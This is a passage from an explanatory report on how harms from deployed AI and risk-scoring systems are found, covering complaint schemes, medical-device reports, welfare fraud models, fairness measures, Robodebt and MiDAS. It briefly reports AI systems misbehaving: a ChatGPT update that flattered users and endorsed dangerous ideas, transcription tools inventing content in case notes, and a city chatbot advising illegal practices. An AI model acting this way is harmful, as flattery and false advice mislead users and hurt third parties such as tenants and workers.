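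Pooling can be as simple as grouping written comments by subject. Dai and colleagues describe a stricter method for detecting unequal treatment, a sequential test from their earlier work that analysts can check after every report. An ordinary test isn't suitable for repeated checks. If a city ran one on each month's new complaints, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 months.

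A simple sequential test, with invented numbers, shows how to avoid this. Say people with limited English make up 20% of the assistant's users, and the city accepts that they may be up to 1.5 times as ready to complain as others. If the assistant serves everyone equally well, no more than about 27% of complaints should come from them. The city wants to know if the true share is nearer 50%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each complaint:

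- for a complaint from the group, multiply by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.83;
- for any other complaint, multiply by 0.50/0.73, or about 0.69.

The city declares a signal when the score reaches 20. If service is equal and complaints arrive independently, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the city keeps watching. If half the complaints come from the group, the score grows by about 26% with every two complaints and reaches 20 after about 26 complaints. The city still needs to know the group's share of users, and the result is only as reliable as the assumed limit of 1.5.

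Vaccine safety is the main precedent. In the United States, patients and doctors can report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and officials look for effects that appear more often than expected. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this pattern sooner.

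Drug regulators can look for possible harms without knowing how many people take a drug, by comparing the mix of reports about it with the mix for other drugs. If 15% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, against 5% of the reports about all other drugs, the drug is worth investigating. An AI regulator could compare products in the same way, though the method fails if a news story prompts people to report one kind of fault about one product.

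An agency can collect reports without looking for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from analysing them together.

### Objections to the proposal

People can't report problems with a system they don't know about. The UK's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) says that claimants are never told this and never see the summary, so a reporting scheme would get no reports from them. The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. If it chose them at random, the failure rate for all summaries was plausibly between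 17% and 28%. Complaints couldn't have produced that estimate, however many there were. But the Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were.

Dai and colleagues accept that a scheme could get too few reports if people don't know about it or find its forms burdensome. They suggest putting a report button inside the product, or showing people what others have reported so that they see a reason to add their own. These ideas could work for a chatbot, but they offer little to someone whose benefit claim was scored by a model they never see.

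Uneven reporting is a problem even when everybody knows about the scheme. Dai and colleagues point to statistical methods that estimate and correct for different reporting rates, and suggest checking a subset of reports. Checking reports reveals false ones, but finding missing ones requires examining cases that nobody complained about, as with the random checks of unflagged benefit claims.

A scheme open to the public can be manipulated, as when people organise floods of bad reviews for a product online. Dai and colleagues take this risk seriously, but argue that only a working scheme can show how bad the problem would be and which incentives would discourage it. That is a fair argument for trials, but it would be a poor reason to let complaints trigger a system's withdrawal automatically. Under their proposal, a signal can simply lead to further investigation.

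Finally, Dai and colleagues worry that nobody will act on reports, and they offer no guarantee against this. YouTube never said whether it changed its recommendations after volunteers documented videos they regretted watching, and outside projects often close when their funding ends. In their best example of quick action, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after users began to complain online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. That fault affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots, so complaints spread in a way they wouldn't for a fault that affects a few hundred disabled tenants.

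### Adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

The FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described harm and 66% a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

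Many reports don't contain enough detail to show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. They could not tell in another 148. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, most of which concerned a handful of products. Devices with few or no reports may be safe or little used, or their errors may go unreported.

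The last possibility is a concern because a wrong prediction seldom looks like a malfunction. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about ten will develop it, and the model has performed as its maker promised. A doctor who sees one of those ten has no fault to report. When a model gives no alert, the doctor may not think of the model at all. Researchers learned how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed only by comparing its scores with records across the whole hospital. Babic and colleagues argue that a reporting system built around individual malfunctions is badly suited to problems such as drift.

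*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, and the most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. So makers do sometimes find and correct wrong results, often early. They are probably better at this when the software makes the same error every time, because engineers can reproduce it, than when a model is only less accurate for some patients.

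### Invented content in social work records

Social workers in the UK increasingly use AI to record conversations and draft case notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, across 17 authorities. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026), and the institute published its findings in February 2026.

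Staff found the faults while checking drafts. One social worker read in a draft that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned, and removed the passage before it reached the official record. Other staff checked less carefully. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen wrong names and irrelevant talk about a cat on a child's file.

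AI transcription tools rely on language models, which can fill gaps in poor audio with plausible text. The tools can also summarise a conversation badly without inventing anything. The institute's researcher Oliver Bruff describes an example in the transcript of a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The note focused on the weather or somebody's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home.

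Nobody knows how often AI errors stay in social work records. Bruff said no social worker reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work. This is to be expected, since people can't report mistakes they have missed. Some social workers spent two minutes checking a document, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Unlike airline staff who report honest mistakes, social workers may also face professional or legal consequences for errors in their notes, which gives them a reason not to report mistakes.

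Most interviewees still valued the tools highly. Some said the tools had halved their paperwork or let them stop working at weekends, and several felt more present in conversations. Parker also reasonably suggests that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. Testing this would mean checking both kinds of notes against recordings. But councils mostly evaluated the tools by the time they saved, and Parker found no detailed evidence on how different tools compare for accuracy or bias.

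A council could estimate its own error rate by comparing a random sample of notes with the audio. If one note in 100 contained a serious invention, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The council would have to do this quickly because some tools delete recordings within 30 days by default, according to *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), which reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE. Once the recording is gone, a parent can't prove in court that a note misquotes them, and can more easily deny something they did say.

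The response has been uneven. Individual social workers corrected the faulty drafts they noticed, some councils barred the tools from statutory work, and some police forces banned them from joint meetings with children. National guidance followed on 20 November 2026, nine months after the institute's findings. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) says the guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The announcement cites a 63% cut in administrative time in a Swindon pilot but gives no figure for errors. The guidance applies only to England and is non-statutory, as the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) states, so councils can still largely decide how to check the notes.

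### New York City's business chatbot

Business owners who asked New York City's chatbot about the law usually had no easy way to spot its errors, unlike social workers, who could catch invented content because they had attended the conversations. The city launched the chatbot in October 2023, and journalists exposed its errors about five months later. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (Lecher, 2024), published in The Markup, reported that the chatbot told landlords they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and said shops could refuse cash, although all three practices are illegal in New York.

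An owner who believed these answers had no reason to complain. Tenants and workers were the most likely to suffer, and they might never learn that a chatbot was involved. This is a strong argument for taking reports from people who don't use a system, as Dai and colleagues want to do, but those people would still need to know that the system had played a part.

The Markup's reporters asked questions whose answers they could check, so their work was closer to an audit than to a complaint. They showed that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, but they couldn't tell what share of its answers were wrong, because they had chosen the questions themselves. The city could have estimated that share by having lawyers grade a random sample of real conversations. It could have started before the launch, with questions from a small group of businesses.

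New York City kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warning that the answers were not legal advice. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" and defended testing it in public, according to the Associated Press. A warning does little to help a business owner who came to the city's website to find out what the law is. In January 2026, almost two years after the first report of the chatbot's unlawful advice, The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down to save money.

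## Pilots and bias audits of welfare risk scores

Few welfare claimants know when a model has scored them, but an agency can find the model's mistakes without waiting for complaints. It can try the model on real cases in a pilot or have auditors compare its errors across groups. Amsterdam did both with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city also let Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, test the model. Lighthouse spent eight months on its tests, and the city ran them on applicants' records and returned the totals.

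### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Before Smart Check, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call people in and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the caseworkers' screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. The city hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

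The model scored each application on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the data had no labels for people they hadn't investigated, a problem known as selective labels. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Staff had given it to over half of the training cases, whereas the old process flagged about 7% of beneficiaries.

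A model trained on such a mix gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of ordinary applications are. A score of 0.56 then means a 56% chance that a training case was worth investigating, but only about a 9% chance for an ordinary application (odds of 56 × 7 to 44 × 93). The model might still rank applications well, but a cut-off of 0.56 would flag far too many.

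### The pre-pilot and the repair

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city judged fairness by comparing each group's false positive share, the percentage of everyone in the group who was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that this harm should fall evenly across groups. By this measure, applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

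Amsterdam ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they launch a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. In a common version, the weights equalize the share of each group labelled worth investigating. Suppose 200 of 500 Western applicants and 300 of 500 non-Western applicants have that label. Each of the 200 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 300 as 0.83, so both groups have the equivalent of 250. Applicants without the label get the reverse weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. Nationality is not an input to the model, but reweighting should make the model rely less on inputs that correlate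 with nationality.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that these parents fared relatively worse after the change.

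Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly overall but still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, unfairly. Testing every combination of these traits soon leaves too few people in each group to detect a difference.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and people it flagged could now face a real investigation. Those dates come from the audit, but the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, gives April to July.

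The model increased the number of investigations, which the city had built it to reduce. Its flags were about as likely to uncover a real problem as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

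The low cut-off probably explains the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The weights came from old cases, so they could have overcorrected if the new applicants differed from the earlier ones.

Some of the differences may also have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in 13. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one pair would differ by chance.

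The bias may instead have come from the people who judged the flagged cases. The caseworkers' flags had also seemed to be wrong more often for women and Dutch applicants. If investigators upheld suspicions against non-Dutch applicants more readily, fewer of those flags would count as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had picked the cases. The pre-pilot results are evidence against this explanation, because experts also checked those flags and found more mistakes among non-Dutch applicants.

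A comparison group would have helped separate these explanations, but Lighthouse Reports says the pilot had none because the model fully replaced the old screening. Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. According to the city's register entry, staff checked the applications the model had flagged, but those checks don't show which applicants caseworkers would have picked without the model. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model, much as Penda did with its clinicians in Kenya.

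### Why fairness measures conflict

Whether Smart Check was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these percentages for the original model, before reweighting. The counts in the first three rows follow from them:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, per 1,000 applicants | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged, per 1,000 | 346 | 530 |
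| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 137 | 177 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by its false positive rate, the share of sound applications it flagged, but against Dutch applicants when judged by its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that were wrong.

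The two measures give different results because the base rate, the share of applicants who were worth investigating, differs between the groups. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who were not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants that is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, so their base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0%, so their base rate is 47.0%.

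With base rate b, share caught c, false positive rate f and false discovery rate d, simple algebra gives

f = b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d) × c.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017 that if a model catches the same share of problems in two groups and its flags are equally reliable for both, its false positive rates must differ when the groups' base rates differ. With Amsterdam's base rates, the false positive rate under these conditions would be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70.

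The city's preferred measure doesn't avoid this conflict. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have been more likely to be investigated.

The city could have narrowed the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in false positive rates, false discovery rates and the share of people flagged by using a much worse model for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in saying that narrowing the first gap must widen one of the other two. The city could have left its treatment of Dutch applicants alone and flagged about 26% of non-Dutch applicants, chosen almost at random. Both error rates would then have matched across the two groups, and the shares flagged would have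 been closer. But the model would have caught only 27% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, down from 59%.

This analysis assumes the recorded base rates are correct, and they may not be. If 47% of applications in both groups were really worth investigating, staff would only have had to mislabel about a quarter of the sound non-Dutch applications to produce the recorded 59.7%. Every measure in the table relies on those labels, so none could reveal the mistake.

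### Whether the pilot succeeded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, didn't think the results were a reason to scrap Smart Check and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The statistics partly support him. At the pilot's pace, a year would bring in about 6,400 applications. Under the same assumptions as before, chance alone would produce a 22% gap between men and women in only about one in 2,500 trials of that size. But more people would have faced needless investigations in the meantime. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

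Better results would not have satisfied the critics. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The council's feedback had already led the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. De Zwart questions whether a city should judge people by data on past behaviour at all, and asks why it doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

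The pilot served its purpose by showing that a model which had passed its tests didn't work in practice, and the city acted on that finding within months, after spending an estimated €535,000. The pilot did much less for applicants, who went back to being screened by caseworkers with biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

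The city has also been slow to correct the public record. Its register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among the system's advantages. The pilot's results had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam used its model for four years without the kind of test that stopped Smart Check. The model ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including their age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. In an average year, the city investigated the 1,000 people at the top of the list. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random, according to the audit by Lighthouse Reports. If random investigations found problems in 20% of cases, investigations chosen by the model would find them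 in 30%, and the other 70% would find nothing.

The city's programmers had written code to check whether the model picked too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed it never used that code. It also said it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal checks found bias it couldn't remove. These statements can both be true, but it's unclear what the city tested and when.

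Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, so it could run an experiment that didn't need outcome data. It made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so any difference came from how the model used gender. Being female, young or a parent raised a person's score, as did speaking poor Dutch.

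The experiment couldn't show whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because Rotterdam provided no results by group. Without them, the auditors couldn't calculate any of the error rates they later compared in Amsterdam. They also had to use the training data, which didn't represent all of the city's welfare recipients.

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to decide whose payments to check. It confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions, which showed that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. Poorer households may well have more overpayments, since their benefits are often more complicated and depend on incomes that change from month to month. But CNAF would need to compare its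 investigators' findings across groups to know whether the higher scores were justified.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since 2021 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that support new claimants until their first regular payment. The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. Staff don't see a score or know that the model made the referral. DWP also sends them a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. These help DWP estimate what the model misses and give staff less reason to assume that every request they see is suspicious.

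DWP blacked out parts of an earlier fairness analysis, so readers couldn't tell which age groups the model wrongly targeted, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is more open. It covers April 2024 to March 2025 and gives two ratios for each group, where 1 means the same as the comparison group:

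| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a result good if both ratios point in the same direction. The result for young claimants meets this test because the model referred them more often and was also right about them more often. The result for claimants aged 55 to 65 does not, and DWP concedes that the model isn't working as well as it would expect for the older groups. DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, but kept using the model in the meantime because it saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

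The result for non-UK nationals shows the same conflict as Amsterdam's figures. Staff found referrals of non-UK nationals correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so the false discovery rates were similar. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it also wrongly referred them at least 2.27 times as often. By Amsterdam's measure, this gap is far bigger than the 30% difference between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants in the pre-pilot.

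DWP's test also passes results that need scrutiny. It rates the outcome for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. But if half of the referrals of single claimants were correct, only 12% of the referrals of couples would be, and couples would be about 46% more likely than single claimants to be wrongly referred. Couples would be at greater risk of wrongful referral if more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct. DWP publishes the ratios without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't check whether couples were wrongly referred more often.

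A referral counts as correct if staff refuse the advance, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate. Checking a random sample of refusals would show how often staff make this mistake. For people whose advances staff approved, the typical delay was one day, which is much milder than a home visit in Amsterdam but can still matter to someone who asked for an advance because they have no money.

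DWP could test the model for bias on only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants the model referred had answered optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. Amnesty International says DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, said DWP had shown it evidence that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. That evidence is useful but limited, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either.

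The model's benefits are modest. DWP says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection, but that ratio doesn't show how many referrals are wrong. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of referred requests would be, and the other 94% would come from honest people. Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Fraud on advances fell by much more than that, mostly because of other controls.

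In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and listed its other measures against fraud. The statement about AI may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to staff who check them before payment. But DWP had already published results by age for that model and could at least have updated them.

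Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. These reviews check whether a claim is still correct, so a mistake could affect someone's regular income, not just a loan. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says DWP's own analyses found disparities in several earlier pilot tools.

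The best time to collect the figures Spencer asked for is during a live test. DWP could choose some claims with the model, some by its existing method and some at random, without telling reviewers how each claim was chosen. It could publish, for each group of claimants, how many people it reviewed and how many of their claims were wrong. Amsterdam's pilot suggests that 1,600 cases would be too few, but a department with millions of claimants could easily review more.

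### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score for a more serious decision, whether to send an investigator when someone reports that a child may be neglected. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each case from 1 to 20, based mainly on the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener sees the score and makes the decision. The county introduced the tool in 2016, and several teams have since studied its effects.

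Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool for the county in 2019. After its launch, call screeners identified more of the children who turned out to need help, without investigating a larger share of reports. The county also opened cases on Black and white children at more similar rates, partly because it opened more cases on white children. But families whom screeners decided not to investigate were no less likely to be reported again. The evaluation compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in the county could have contributed to the results.

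Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the tool would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated if it had made the decisions alone. Call screeners who used the score alongside their own judgment reduced the gap to nine points. This doesn't contradict the Stanford evaluation, which compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't. The county has never let the tool decide alone, but an agency that removed its screeners to save money could widen racial disparities.

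For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which provided further evidence that the screeners matter. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The screeners had other information, including what the caller had said.

The score also has a label problem because the outcome it predicts, a child's removal from home, is the county's own decision. If officials remove Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, the model will learn to give Black families higher scores. The tool's developers checked it against hospital records, which don't depend on the county's decisions, and found that children with the highest scores had gone to hospital with injuries about three times as often as children with the lowest. The score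 therefore reflects some real danger as well as the county's habits, but it could still be biased between children in equal danger.

None of these studies measured whether fewer children were hurt once the county started using the tool. Hospital records could help answer that too, if the county first gave the tool's next version to a random half of its call screeners.

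## Public inquiries and court rulings on automated benefit decisions

Amsterdam ended Smart Check a few months after its live pilot went badly. Four much larger benefit systems caused far more harm before anyone intervened, and one is still running. Most of what the public knows about them comes from inquiries, court cases and official reviews. Inquiries and courts can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, so they can establish who knew about a fault and when. But inquiries and court cases usually start only after many people have complained, so they can't show how common such failures are.

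### Australia: Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had earned money in a year when they also claimed benefits. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), which reprints the public inquiry's overview, explains how debts were calculated. Software compared the annual pay employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the two differed, the agency asked the person to explain online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

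Australian law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. Averaging income therefore works for people with steady pay but can produce large errors for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports that she has no income, and receives the full benefit for the second half.

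| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | No claim | $75 |

The software would calculate that she was overpaid $425 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of $5,525, or about $6,078 with the 10% penalty the agency could add, although she owes nothing. Students are especially likely to face such false debts because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

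Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly $4,000 per person. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

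The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. From 2016, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions also questioned averaged debts, according to Shorten's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was a minister in the government that set up the inquiry and a political opponent of those who had run the scheme.

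Robodebt began after that first legal advice and ran for more than four years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone was not a legal basis for demanding money. The government stopped raising debts on that basis in November and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later cancelled debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes. It settled a class action in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

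### The Netherlands: childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications staff should examine. The model learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

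A separate rule determined how much a parent lost. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill had to repay the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't show that she had paid €300 of her share would have had to repay all €10,000, while a proportionate rule might have cost her a few hundred euros. Officials also treated many paperwork mistakes as fraud.

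JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that more than 20,000 parents, many from immigrant backgrounds, were falsely accused. It attributes the accusations to an automated system, which puts too much of the blame on software. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators distrusted a childcare agency and stopped payments to its customers as a group. If the authority had picked parents at random, those with incomplete papers would still have faced ruinous repayment demands. With a proportionate repayment rule, the model would still have singled out non-citizens for checks, which is wrong in itself, but far fewer families would have lost their savings or homes.

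In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. An in-house lawyer had given similar advice that spring. The highest administrative court continued to accept the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It had promised at least €30,000 to every parent recognised as a victim, but assessing the claims took years.

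### Michigan: MiDAS

The US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. According to Government Technology, the system issued fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases dating back as far as 2007.

MiDAS had a rule that closely resembled Robodebt's: it averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and treated the result as evidence of work in weeks when the person had claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. The software could also penalise claimants who averaged their own pay. Northern Express describes a claimant who was paid every two weeks and halved each payment to work out her weekly income, while her employer reported her exact pay for each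 week. MiDAS flagged the mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. Fraud requires intent, which a difference between two pay records can't establish.

The figure people usually quote for MiDAS is a 93% error rate. It comes from the state's own review and covers only part of the caseload:

| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
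| Made with some staff involvement (to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All those reviewed by August 2017 where the person had not appealed | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |

The counts in the first row come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), which reports a total of 53,633 fraud findings for the period. The second row is from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third is from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

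These percentages are false discovery rates, so they don't show how likely an honest claimant was to face an accusation. A reversal also doesn't always mean the person was innocent. In the second group, 72% of reversals involved averaged wages. The agency reversed such cases unless an employer supplied weekly pay figures, and many employers were slow to cooperate. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming, but the state had accused all of them of fraud without adequate evidence.

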